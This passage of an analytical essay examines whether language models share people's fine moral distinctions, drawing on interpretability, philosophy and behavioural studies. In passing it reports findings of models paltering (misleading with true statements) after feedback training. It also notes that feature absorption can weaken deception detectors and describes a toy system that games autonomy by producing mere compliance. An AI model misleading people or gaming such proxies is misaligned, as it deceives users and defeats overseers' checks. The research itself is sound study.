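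Pushing the activations from "plant" towards "animal" multiplied the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170. On average, it barely changed the odds of a reptile word over a mammal word, but the changes for individual pairs had a standard deviation of 1.22 on a natural-log scale, or a factor of about 3.4 in either direction. Changing a coarse distinction can therefore disturb particular fine ones even if the average barely changes.

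According to the theory, a perfect "animal" vector would also give every animal word exactly the same score, so the score couldn't show that some animals are more typical than others. Park and colleagues expect real scores to vary somewhat. They included only categories with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary, so the test covers broad categories like "mammal" much better than narrow ones like "beagle".

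In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the right angles would appear almost anywhere. They found similar patterns for categories made of random objects, and even for an untrained model's vectors. The vectors for "joy" and "sadness" were also at right angles, though you would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. They attribute the right angles to whitening, a step in which Park and colleagues rescale the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. Whitening pushes most words' vectors towards right angles with one another, and random vectors with 2,048 numbers are nearly at right angles even without it.

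The difference between a word's vector and its category's vector can be at right angles to the category's vector even when the category means nothing. If six words have vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another, we can call any three of them "bleggs", as Golechha and colleagues do. The vector for "blegg" is the average of the three. Its dot product with each of the three words is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself, so the difference between each word and "blegg" is exactly at right angles to "blegg".

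Park and colleagues' controls partly answer this objection. When they shuffled the vectors among the words but used every word in each category, the right angles remained. When they chose 70 per cent of the words separately for each category, the right angles remained for the real vectors but not for the shuffled ones. The test with held-out words is stronger evidence than the right angles, because it failed completely after shuffling. A category of random objects should also fail it, because knowing most of its members doesn't help predict the rest. The model's vectors therefore contain many WordNet categories, but right angles alone are poor evidence of this.

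*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) attributes this structure to how often words appear together in text. Words closer together in WordNet tend to appear together more often. In the paper's fitted formula, each extra step between two words reduces a measure of how often they appear together by about 71 per cent. Embeddings built from this formula alone separate animals from plants most strongly, then birds from fish and flowers from trees. They also reproduce Park and colleagues' near-right angles. Nava and Wyart found the same coarse-to-fine order in Gemma 2B, so the structure is real, but the model doesn't need a special mechanism for hierarchies to produce it.

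### Is it the tool or the model?

When an autoencoder has no feature for a fine distinction, researchers should check whether the model can make the distinction before they conclude that it is missing. They can ask the model about new examples, and they can also train a probe on labelled examples and test it on others. The two results together narrow down the explanation:

| Model's answers | Probe | Likely explanation |
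|---|---|---|
| Agree with people | Succeeds | The autoencoder missed or merged the distinction |
| Agree with people | Fails | The model represents it in another layer, or in a form a linear probe can't read |
| Disagree with people | Succeeds | The model has the information but doesn't use it as people do |
| Disagree with people | Fails | The model probably lacks the distinction |

Changing the activations along the probe's direction, as Sakata and colleagues did, would then show whether that direction affects the answers. Probes can introduce errors, though. Sakata and colleagues' method correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans (whales and their relatives) but put them with fish instead of mammals. The researchers had kept only relations that the model got right in a multiple-choice test, so this error probably came from their method, not the model.

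The opposite mistake is to trust a feature because it has a neat name. Grandien and colleagues found a "birds" feature that had various kinds of bird under it, but also angels, probably because they have wings and feathers. Another feature, "pool", covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. The autoencoder used activations from CLIP, whose training captions use "pool" for both the water and the game. Someone who saw only photographs of sparrows and swimming pools would have given these features the same names without noticing that they also covered angels and billiard tables.

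Chanin and colleagues point out that most studies of autoencoders look mainly at the examples that activate a feature most. These tend to be clear cases, on which the feature and people are most likely to agree. A better test would use borderline cases and near neighbours, including ones that don't activate the feature. Researchers would ask people to judge the same cases, then compare the feature's activity with the majority's answer and with how much people disagreed. They would repeat this with dictionaries of different sizes and with new training runs. If the boundary moves each time, it probably comes from the autoencoder. If it stays in place, the next step is to ask the model directly about borderline cases, such as whether an angel is a bird.

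The same test would work for features that seem to represent emotions, social meaning or dishonesty. In the sentence about Thursday's board meeting, researchers could change only what the speaker believes, so that it is a lie in one version and a misleading truth in the other. Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption is a particular problem for anyone relying on a feature to detect deceptive behaviour. If a "lying" feature does not activate when somebody praises an ugly present, a politeness feature may have absorbed white lies, even though the model still classifies them as lies.

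## Which distinctions carry value, and are they fine ones?

A model that mistakes white lies for mere politeness is a problem only if people's values depend on the difference. Premise 2 is that they generally do depend on fine differences like this one. The table lists some value-relevant distinctions and how broad each one is:

| Distinction | Level | What separates the two |
|---|---|---|
| Person or thing | Broad | Whether it can be hurt or wronged |
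| Alive or dead | Broad | Whether its life has ended |
| Murder or manslaughter | Narrow: both are unlawful killings | Mainly what the killer intended |
| Lie or honest mistake | Narrow: both are usually false statements | What the speaker believed |
| Consent or mere compliance | Narrow: the person goes along either way | Whether they agreed freely |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Narrow: both change somebody's mind | Whether the influence works through good reasons |
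| Edible or deadly mushroom | Narrow: both are mushrooms | Whether it contains a poison |

The two broad distinctions matter a great deal. Most of what people think about harm and rights depends on whether something is a person, and a system that got this wrong would be dangerous even if it handled everything else well.

Most of the narrow distinctions depend on what somebody intended, believed or freely chose. Intention separates murder from most manslaughter, and a lie from an honest mistake. The same question about intention comes up in many categories of act, but each distinction looks fine because it falls inside a single category, such as killing.

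Measuring how much of the difference in value each distinction accounts for is more useful than counting the rows. A count wouldn't settle premise 2, because anyone could add more broad or narrow distinctions to the list.

### How much value a distinction captures

Suppose we give every act a number for how good or bad it is. The variance of these numbers is their average squared distance from the mean, so it is large when some acts are much better than others. If we sort the acts into categories, the variance divides into two parts:

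total variance = variance between categories + average variance within them

or, in symbols,

V = Σ_c P(c) × (m_c − m)² + Σ_c P(c) × V_c

P(c) is the share of acts in category c, m_c is their average value, V_c is the variance of their values, and m is the average value of all acts. Sorting acts by category captures the variance in value between categories but misses the variance within them.

Take four equally common kinds of statement, with invented values:

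| | Speaker doesn't mean to deceive | Speaker means to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| True | Candid truth: 0 | Misleading truth: −6 |
| False | Honest mistake: −2 | Lie: −8 |

The average value is −4. The squared distances from it are 16, 4, 4 and 16, so the variance, which is their average, is 10. If we sort the statements by whether they are true, the true ones average −3 and the false ones −5. Each average is 1 away from −4, so this sorting accounts for 1² = 1 of the 10. If we sort by intent to deceive, the averages are −1 and −7. Each is 3 away from −4, so this sorting accounts for 3² = 9 of the 10.

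Sorting statements by truth and sorting them by intent both give two categories, so neither sorting is finer than the other. Someone who knows only whether statements are true has to split both categories to capture the remaining 9, and might conclude that value depends on fine distinctions. But splitting the intent categories further adds only 1, so in this case value depends more on which distinction is drawn than on how fine it is.

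The measure is closely related to category utility. For a feature that is either present or absent, the sum in the category utility formula is also the variance between categories. The measure here uses value in place of features and doesn't divide by the number of categories. Splitting a category therefore never lowers the amount captured, so a finer sorting supports premise 2 only if it captures much more than any coarse sorting would.

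How much value a fine distinction carries depends partly on a person's moral views. With the values above, the difference between lies and misleading truths accounts for only 0.5 of the total variance of 10, or 5 per cent. Somebody closer to Kant might think misleading truths no worse than honest mistakes and rate both at −2. The total variance is then 9, and sorting by intent captures only 4. The difference between lies and misleading truths accounts for 4.5, or half the total. Premise 2 describes this person's values much better than the first person's.

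How much of the variance a distinction captures also depends on how common each kind of statement is. If 97 per cent of statements are candid truths and each other kind makes up 1 per cent, sorting by truth captures about 47 per cent of the variance instead of 10. Sorting by intent still captures much more, at 94 per cent.

A distinction can also capture a small share of the variance and still matter a lot. Suppose breaking a chair by accident has a value of 0, breaking it on purpose −2, killing a person by accident −60 and murder −100. If all four are equally common, the distinction between people and things captures about 89 per cent of the variance. But the gap of 40 between the two kinds of killing is much larger than any gap among the statements. Using share of variance as the measure also assumes that all these values fit on one scale, which people who consider some acts absolutely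 forbidden would deny.

### Categories built around a goal

People often group together things of different kinds. In *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure* (1985), the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou compared ordinary taxonomic categories with goal-derived ones, such as foods to eat on a diet. He looked at three things that might make an item a typical member: how similar it is to the category's other members, how close it comes to an ideal that serves the goal, and how often people think they meet it as a member of the category.

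Similarity to other members predicted typicality in the taxonomic categories but not in the goal-derived ones. Closeness to an ideal and frequency predicted it in both. The ideal for diet foods is zero calories, which few foods achieve, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. It also reports that in later studies, closeness to an ideal predicted typicality in every kind of category examined. Even among vegetables, more nutritious ones seem to be better examples. The tree experts who thought very tall trees were the best examples of trees fit this pattern.

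Deceptive statements are arguably more like diet foods than like birds, because they share an aim rather than a form. The true remark about Wednesday's board meeting belongs with an outright lie because both are meant to mislead. If deceptive statements are grouped by aim, knowing what the average one looks like may be a poor guide to which ones people consider the clearest cases.

People can also keep two ways of sorting the same things. *Food for thought* (Ross and Murphy, 1999) reports seven studies in which people listed categories of food, rated foods as members of them and sorted foods into groups. People organized foods both by kind, such as breads and meats, and by occasion, such as breakfast foods and snacks. *Induction with cross-classified categories* (Murphy and Ross, 1999) gives the example of a bagel, which is both a bread and a breakfast food. Knowing it is a bread helps you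 guess its ingredients, and knowing it is a breakfast food helps you guess when somebody will eat it.

Dividing bread into ever narrower types would never produce the category of breakfast foods, which also includes eggs. Likewise, dividing false statements into ever narrower types would never produce the category of deceptive statements, because some of those are true. These studies show that grouping things of different kinds is an ordinary ability, so a test based only on a taxonomy would miss some of the categories people use. They don't show that people's moral categories work like their food categories.

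### Can an outsider see what cruel acts have in common?

Some philosophers go further and argue that no neutral way of sorting acts, however fine, would match our evaluative categories. Their argument concerns what Bernard Williams called thick concepts, such as "cruel", "generous" and "tactful", which both describe and evaluate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts them with thin concepts such as "bad". Calling an act bad tells you little more than that the speaker disapproves, while calling it selfish also tells you that somebody put herself ahead of others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* counts "murder" as thick, because calling a killing murder evaluates it as well as describing it.

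The argument comes from work by the philosopher John McDowell. Applied to cruelty, it runs as follows:

1. If "cruel" were just a neutral description plus disapproval, an outsider could learn the description and pick out the acts that insiders call cruel, without understanding what they find wrong with them.
2. No outsider could do this.
3. So "cruel" isn't just a neutral description plus disapproval.

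An outsider here is somebody who doesn't share the insiders' values and can't imagine sharing them. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes examples from Margaret Little that support the claim that such a person would fail to work out which acts insiders would call cruel. It can be cruel to kick a dog, tease somebody who is easily hurt or forget a friend when sending out party invitations, but it isn't cruel to cause pain during a spinal tap. Little thinks you can't say what the cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, makes a similar point about tact. Leaving a conversation quietly can be tactful, but so can interrupting somebody rudely to save them from a blunder.

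Philosophers call this idea shapelessness. It means that the acts an evaluative concept covers have no real similarity that you could describe in non-evaluative terms. It is compatible with the view, which most philosophers accept, that two acts can't differ in value unless they also differ in some non-evaluative way. If that view is right, sorting acts finely enough by their non-evaluative features would capture all the variance in value, because all the acts in a category would be equally good or bad. But the sorting might be an enormous list of cases, with no non-evaluative rule for adding the next one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), philosophers who believe in moral principles and those who don't generally agree that such a list wouldn't count as a principle.

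Shapelessness would therefore be a reason to doubt that value depends on finer neutral categories. There are several objections to shapelessness and to the argument about outsiders.

Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka reject the claim that an outsider could succeed if the concept had separate parts. On their analysis, calling a distribution of goods "just" means that it is good and that it has certain properties that make any distribution good, though the word's meaning doesn't specify which properties these are. The evaluation and the description are separate, but an outsider would still fail because she wouldn't know which properties make a distribution good. Roberts agrees that the argument defeats only those analyses in which the neutral description alone picks out the right cases. She adds that nobody has conclusive arguments for or against shapelessness itself.

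Others think an outsider could succeed. R. M. Hare argued that she could notice similarities among the things insiders describe with a word like "chaste", and use those similarities to judge new cases. In 2000, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued more generally that people learn a concept from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new ones. They concluded that the examples must share some pattern that people have picked up, even if nobody can put it into words.

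Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends shapelessness against this objection. One reply, taken from Jonathan Dancy, uses Rosch's work on typicality. People may learn "bird" from the properties of typical birds, without learning any property that all birds share. Another reply, based on McDowell, is that insiders group acts together because they share interests and reactions. Tsu's example is an adult in a colourful costume who dances for his aged parents. Chinese people may recognize this as filial piety, while a foreigner could watch several such dances without understanding why the term applies.

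Anyone who gives the reply about typical birds concedes a good deal, though, because an outsider who can describe typical cases of cruelty in neutral terms can learn to recognize them and will go wrong mainly on unusual ones. She would agree with insiders that kicking a dog is cruel, but might not agree with them about the forgotten invitation.

Väyrynen objects that none of this is special to value. "Horse" and "red" are notoriously hard to define in independent terms, and it is probably impossible to say what all painful experiences have in common without using the concept of pain. If "cruel" is hard to define for the same general reasons, its lack of a neutral definition has no special significance for ethics. It also gives no reason to think a learner who can acquire "painful" from examples couldn't acquire "cruel". In any case, language models aren't obviously outsiders in McDowell's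 sense, because they learn from text in which people call things cruel and argue about why.

### More detail doesn't always mean finer concepts

Moral judgments can change when you learn more about a case, which may seem to support premise 2. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith describe somebody who breaks a promise. You first think this was wrong, then right when you learn that it saved a life, then wrong again when you learn that many more people died as a result.

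Each step adds detail to the description, but the details that change the verdict are about who lives and who dies, which is a very broad distinction. A system would need to combine several broad facts correctly to follow this case, without having to separate closely related concepts.

Smaller facts can have the same effect. Simon Kirchin, whom Väyrynen also quotes, imagines a young child who desperately wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it might be cruel, but it could be kind if you are worried about her teeth. If somebody has just hurt her feelings, it might be kinder to share it after all. Each fact is easy to understand on its own, but it is hard to see how each one affects the importance of the others.

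Some philosophers, called holists about reasons, think any consideration can count for an action in one context and against it in another. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it at a party and a reason not to make it at a funeral. If holism is true, a system could draw every distinction as people do and still reach different verdicts, because it weighs the same facts differently in a given context.

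### Does losing one value lose most of them?

Yudkowsky's argument in *Value is Fragile* also depends on how values combine. It can be set out like this:

1. Human value has many separate components.
2. For some of them, losing just that one would remove almost all the value of the future, even if the others survived.
3. A mind that lacks one of these components won't acquire it by itself.
4. So a future shaped by such a mind would probably contain almost nothing of worth.

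*Complexity of value* supports the idea that human values have many components by citing the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake. The list includes life, consciousness, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, peace and novelty. Most of these are very broad, so human values could be too complex to reduce to a few simple rules because of the number of components, even if none of them required a fine distinction.

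Yudkowsky imagines a machine that has every human value except concern for conscious experience, to show how much one component can matter. The machine makes real discoveries, but no conscious being is there to enjoy them. He isn't sure that such a machine is possible. He also says that there is more than one component whose loss would be ruinous, but that this isn't true of every component. The component missing here is again broad, because the distinction between a conscious being and an unconscious machine is close to that between a person and a thing.

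Yudkowsky uses boredom to argue that a mind won't acquire a missing component by itself. He attributes human boredom to our evolution and doesn't expect every intelligent mind to dislike repetition. He argues that most goal-seeking systems would explore only as much as was efficient, then repeat the best option they had found.

The claim that losing one component can remove most of the value is easier to dispute. *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile while someone is defining them but fairly robust once a system has them. In its toy model, a world has a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, and its value equals its lowest component score.

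We can extend this model to compare omitting a component with making a moderate error in measuring it. Suppose a system has 1,000 units of effort, and each unit raises one component's score by 1. If it counts all 100 components correctly, it gives each of them 10 units, and the value of the world is 10. If it omits autonomy, it divides its effort among the other 99, and the value is 0 because autonomy gets nothing. If it includes autonomy but counts every unit of it twice, autonomy gets about 5 units, and the value falls by about half, to 5.

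The result also depends on using the worst score. If a world's value were the average of its components' scores, it would still be 10 in this model when autonomy is omitted. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works only if the other components can't make up for a low score on some components. That is plausible for consciousness but less so for, for example, good reputation, which is also on Frankena's list.

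*Formalizing the fragility of values* likewise argues that small changes in values usually have small effects. For example, if the value lost is the square of the distance from an ideal, aiming 0.1 away from it loses only 0.01. But some changes that look small are disastrous. Putting a single minus sign in front of the whole formula makes the system aim for the worst possible outcome.

These objections suggest that confusing two similar concepts would usually do less damage than omitting a component of value. The exception is when one concept is easier to produce and can be counted as the other. Suppose the system in the toy model takes autonomy into account but can't tell consent from compliance. If compliance takes less effort to obtain, the system will produce compliance and count it as autonomy. Real consent could then fall to nothing, just as if the system had left autonomy out.

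The same could happen with Yudkowsky's example of a mind that feels it has made great discoveries without making any. The future it creates would be equally empty whether the mind didn't care about the difference or couldn't detect it. This partly supports premise 2, but only for fine distinctions between something people value and an easier imitation of it. The distinction between persuasion and manipulation is probably one of these, because manipulating people can be easier than giving them good reasons. The argument doesn't extend to murder and manslaughter, because people value neither, and the distinction matters mainly for blame and punishment.

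## Do models agree with people on fine moral distinctions?

A system meant to protect consent usually has to distinguish consent from mere compliance without a reminder, so it may not be enough for a model to draw the distinction when asked.

### What comes to mind for "justice"

*The Grounding Gap* tests the difference between having information about abstract words and using it unprompted. The researchers asked 21 models to list four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, as people had done in an earlier study. For "justice", a person might list "a judge", "relief", "two people sharing fairly" and "law". The researchers sorted the answers into four groups: things people perceive or do, inner states and emotions, social content, and associations with other words. For each group, they checked whether the nouns for which people gave many answers of that kind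 were also the ones for which the models did.

No model's average correlation with people exceeded 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.26. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer inner states and emotions. They gave about as many physical properties as people overall, but often for different words.

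The ceiling of 0.97 is demanding because it compares group averages. A single person listing four properties per noun would probably fall well short of it. The human lists also came from a study of German words, while the models worked with English translations. But a second experiment, with 235 abstract words from a different study, found almost the same gap, with the best models at 0.37 and the ceiling at 0.92. In both experiments the models resembled one another more than they resembled people, so the gap isn't just noise from short lists.

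The models did much better when the researchers named the dimension to rate. The researchers asked how strongly each of 751 nouns relates to 14 dimensions, including emotion and morality. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, against a ceiling of about 0.87, and larger models did better than smaller ones. For the 93 words in both tasks, models reached 78 per cent of the ceiling when rating and 32 per cent when listing.

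Models have much of this information but don't bring it up the way people do. For example, a model might rate "humiliation" as highly emotional, yet leave out the victim's feelings when someone asks for help with a practical joke. The study didn't test whether this happens when models give advice. Chatbot training may be part of the cause, because models without it matched people's lists moderately better.

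### Good acts and bad acts

Early tests that asked models directly for moral judgments suggested that they agreed with people almost perfectly. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings with people's. The researchers gave the model 16 scenarios, then tested it on 464 others, according to Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023). The correlation with people's ratings was 0.95.

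The scenarios came from published psychology studies, so they, or very similar ones, may have been in the model's training data. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) therefore changed a few words, or even a single letter, in 30 of them to alter their meaning. They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original scenarios or the new ones, from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets, including Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments.

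These are some of the average ratings:

| Original act | Changed act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | Rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Closing a lift door before an elderly neighbour gets in | An elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
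| Helping a man in a wheelchair across a busy intersection | Into a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |

The models agreed with people far less about the new scenarios, and their ratings moved less:

| Rater | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, changed | Average shift in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
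| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

The high correlations on the original scenarios are weak evidence that models agree with people on fine distinctions. People rated 16 of the 30 acts as clearly good and the other 14 as clearly bad. The difference between these two groups accounts for about 98 per cent of the variance in people's average ratings. A rater that gave every good act one score and every bad act another would therefore have a correlation of 0.99 with people, even though it didn't distinguish a small kindness from a great one.

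Copying people's ratings of the original scenarios, and ignoring the new wording, would give a correlation of 0.54 with their ratings of the changed versions. GPT-4o-mini, at 0.53, did no better than this baseline, and Llama and Centaur did only a little better.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalize based on similar wording rather than similar meaning. But some of the new scenarios are very odd, and people may have misread a few of them too. For example, on average they approved of helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection. The models may have treated some changes as misprints, although they were instructed that strange wording was not an error. The models are also old, and newer ones may be less likely to miss such changes.

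Other studies find that models react to changes that shouldn't matter. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) shows that models' choices can depend on whether the options are labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added unrelated text to scenarios with a fairly clear right answer. Negative text made models 5 to 15 per cent less likely to choose the moral action, and even neutral text had an effect of 2 to 8 per cent. Small differences between a model's verdicts on two similar cases are therefore weak evidence that it draws a moral distinction, unless researchers also vary the labels and wording.

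### Acting and standing by

Many people judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, which psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with a representative sample of 285 people in the United States. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

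A second study, with 474 people, confirmed this and found another bias. Most models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could change with the phrasing of the question. For example, a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to report a fraud and when asked whether to keep quiet about it. People didn't show this bias. Both biases also appeared in a third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

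Chatbot training probably causes these two biases. Cheung and colleagues found neither bias in Llama 3.1 before that training, and Centaur didn't have them either. So the omission bias doesn't show that language models can't weigh acts and omissions as people do.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend is ready to put down a badly injured deer. He either waits for your instruction or will go ahead unless you stop him. A model that favours euthanasia in both versions should answer "yes" to giving the instruction and "no" to stopping him. Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias. In all three model families where they compared two sizes, the larger model had less of it:

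| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55% (12B) | 30% (27B) |
| Llama 3.1 | 49% (8B) | 11% (70B) |
| Qwen3.5 | 27% (9B) | 17% (27B) |

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, at 6 per cent. But it answered "yes" to both questions in another 23 per cent of pairs, so its preferred outcome depended on the framing in about 29 per cent of pairs.

These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had a model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher and kept only the scenarios on which the answers differed. The average rate of omission bias was about 30 per cent on these scenarios, compared with 17 per cent on a random selection.

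Two "no" answers can also express a coherent moral view. You might think that you shouldn't order the deer's death and that you have no business stopping your friend. People who think it is worse to do harm than to allow it will sometimes answer this way. Lee and colleagues measured how often models favour inaction, but they didn't test people on the same pairs, so we can't tell from their results whether models favour it more than people do.

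Models do draw one distinction in the same direction as most people. In the trolley problem, you can pull a lever to turn a runaway trolley away from several people and towards one. In the footbridge dilemma, you can save the group only by pushing a man into the trolley's path, which people generally find much harder to accept. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put each question to two OpenAI models 1,000 times. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever in 41.5 per cent of its answers and never advised pushing the man. o1-mini advised pulling the lever in 99.2 per cent and pushing the man in 40.1 per cent. Both models advised pushing less often than pulling the lever, but o1-mini advised sacrificing one person far more often than GPT-4o in both dilemmas. The models must have been trained on many discussions of these well-known dilemmas, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar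 cases.

### Similar verdicts, different motives

A model could reach the same verdict as people on an act but attribute different motives to the person who did it. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found this in a case about whistleblowing. A physician learns of fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models and two groups of people (125 and 742) rated the physician's character and motives on a six-point scale.

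The models ranked the four choices much as people did. In the comparison with the smaller group, their character ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95. But each correlation uses only four averages, so a high value is easy to reach. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92 even though it rated the physician's character almost the same for staying silent and for going to the newspaper.

The motives differed more. The table shows how the ratings changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent:

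| Rating of the physician | People | Range of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Hostility towards a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People saw the whistleblower as dutiful but somewhat more hostile, and no more eager to help others. Every model's answers indicated a stronger wish to help.

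Disagreement among people doesn't seem large enough to explain the gap between models and people. The two human groups heard slightly different versions of the story and differed in age and background, yet their ratings of duty were only 0.34 points apart on average, and their ratings of helpfulness and hostility didn't differ reliably. The models were typically 1.1 to 1.4 points away from the human averages. The models' very frequent use of the top of the scale can't explain why reporting the fraud raised their ratings of helpfulness and left people's unchanged.

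This is the clearest case in which models match people's overall moral judgment but not the finer judgments that accompany it. It doesn't show that these motives influenced the models' verdicts, because the models gave all the ratings in a single response.

Research on models' internals hasn't settled how they reach such verdicts. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) used closely matched moral and non-moral pairs, and found that a harm to others affected models' behaviour more than the same harm to oneself in 11 of 28 combinations of model and question format, and less in none. But the internal components that the researchers could identify responded to the two kinds of harm in almost the same way.

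### Lies, consent and manipulation

The difference between lying and misleading matters less to many people's moral judgments than philosophers might expect. *Is lying morally different from misleading?* presented 761 people with ten matched pairs of cases. In one pair, Dennis wants Rebecca to believe that he isn't going to Paul's party. In one case he lies to her, and in the other he misleads her by saying only "I have to work". People generally judged lying and misleading to be morally equivalent.

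A model that drew the line between lying and misleading in an unusual place would therefore seldom disagree with these people about what is wrong, though it could still disagree with someone who shares Kant's view. Nobody appears to have given models the same ten pairs, so we don't know whether they also treat lying and misleading as equally bad.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback was associated with more frequent and more harmful paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A test that checks only whether a model's statements are true would miss paltering, even if the model could identify it when asked.

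*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) directly compares models with people on consent. It repeats a study by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers in which a customer buys a product only to collect reward points for a trip. In one version, the shop assistant lies about what the product is. In the other, the assistant describes the product correctly but falsely promises points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, but they also thought he consented more when told that lie. Legal doctrine implies the opposite, because it treats a lie that matters more as a greater threat to consent.

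Eight models answered the same questions in the roles of 202 invented people. Seven of the models also attributed more consent when the lie was about points, reproducing a subtle human pattern that doesn't follow from the legal rule. But Sommers published her results in 2020, so the models may have learned the pattern from them.

The models differed much more from people in their ratings of consent. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's average ratings were 3.68 for the lie about the product and 4.72 for the lie about points. The models' averages were 2.08 and 2.42. On average, people slightly agreed that the customer had consented when the lie was about points, while the models' ratings mostly indicated that he hadn't. The newest of these models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old. The study is also about deception, so it doesn't show whether models can tell free agreement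 from compliance under pressure.

The same article found that models can exaggerate a distinction that people make. People rated skipping a precaution as about 5 points more negligent, on a 21-point scale, when 90 per cent of others take it than when 10 per cent do. The difference in the models' ratings was almost twice as large.

Tests of persuasion and manipulation mostly ask models to label conversations. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a model labelled the tactics that AI agents used on one another, and people who checked its work rejected around a third of the labels for manipulation, compared with around a fifth for most other techniques. The examples in the model's instructions were broader than the definitions, and the model followed the examples, so it counted reframing a finding as manipulation. Better examples might remove part of the disagreement. When two annotators checked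 the same labels, they agreed with each other on only 437 of 595 questions, or 73 per cent.

Human disagreement doesn't explain everything, though. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models generally agreed with one another less than human annotators did when labelling persuasive strategies, especially in categories that need more subjective judgment. These tests also cover only part of the question. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) separates identifying manipulation from judging how wrong it is, and a model could match people on the first but not the second.

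### Which people?

Averages hide disagreement about moral questions too. When Schröder and colleagues asked about freeing rightfully convicted prisoners, people's ratings averaged −1.35 on a scale from −4 to 4. The standard deviation was 2.93, so many ratings must have been far from that average.

Researchers sometimes try to reproduce this variety by telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person. Wu and Dreher gave their models invented ages, genders and student status, but these made little difference. An age gap of almost 16 years changed the ratings by at most 0.22 points. The published human data didn't include each person's age, so Wu and Dreher couldn't check how much real people's ratings vary with age.

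Models' moral judgments change with the language of the question, but they don't necessarily match those of the people who speak it. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) asked models whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. Their preferences varied between languages and sometimes differed strongly from people's. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared models' moral ratings in nine languages. Fifteen of its scenarios depended on how well a country's institutions work, and nine didn't. If models had absorbed the experience of each language's speakers, you would expect their ratings to vary more between languages in the first group, but the ratings didn't.

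Models can also draw distinctions that people don't. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked people and models for their opinions of somebody who makes a statistical judgment about a butcher, a firefighter or a construction worker. The profession hardly affected people's opinions but strongly affected the models'. The models' opinions also changed with the order of the cases, which suggests that some of these extra distinctions came from how the cases were presented rather than from a more refined moral view.

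### Broad and narrow moral distinctions in one test

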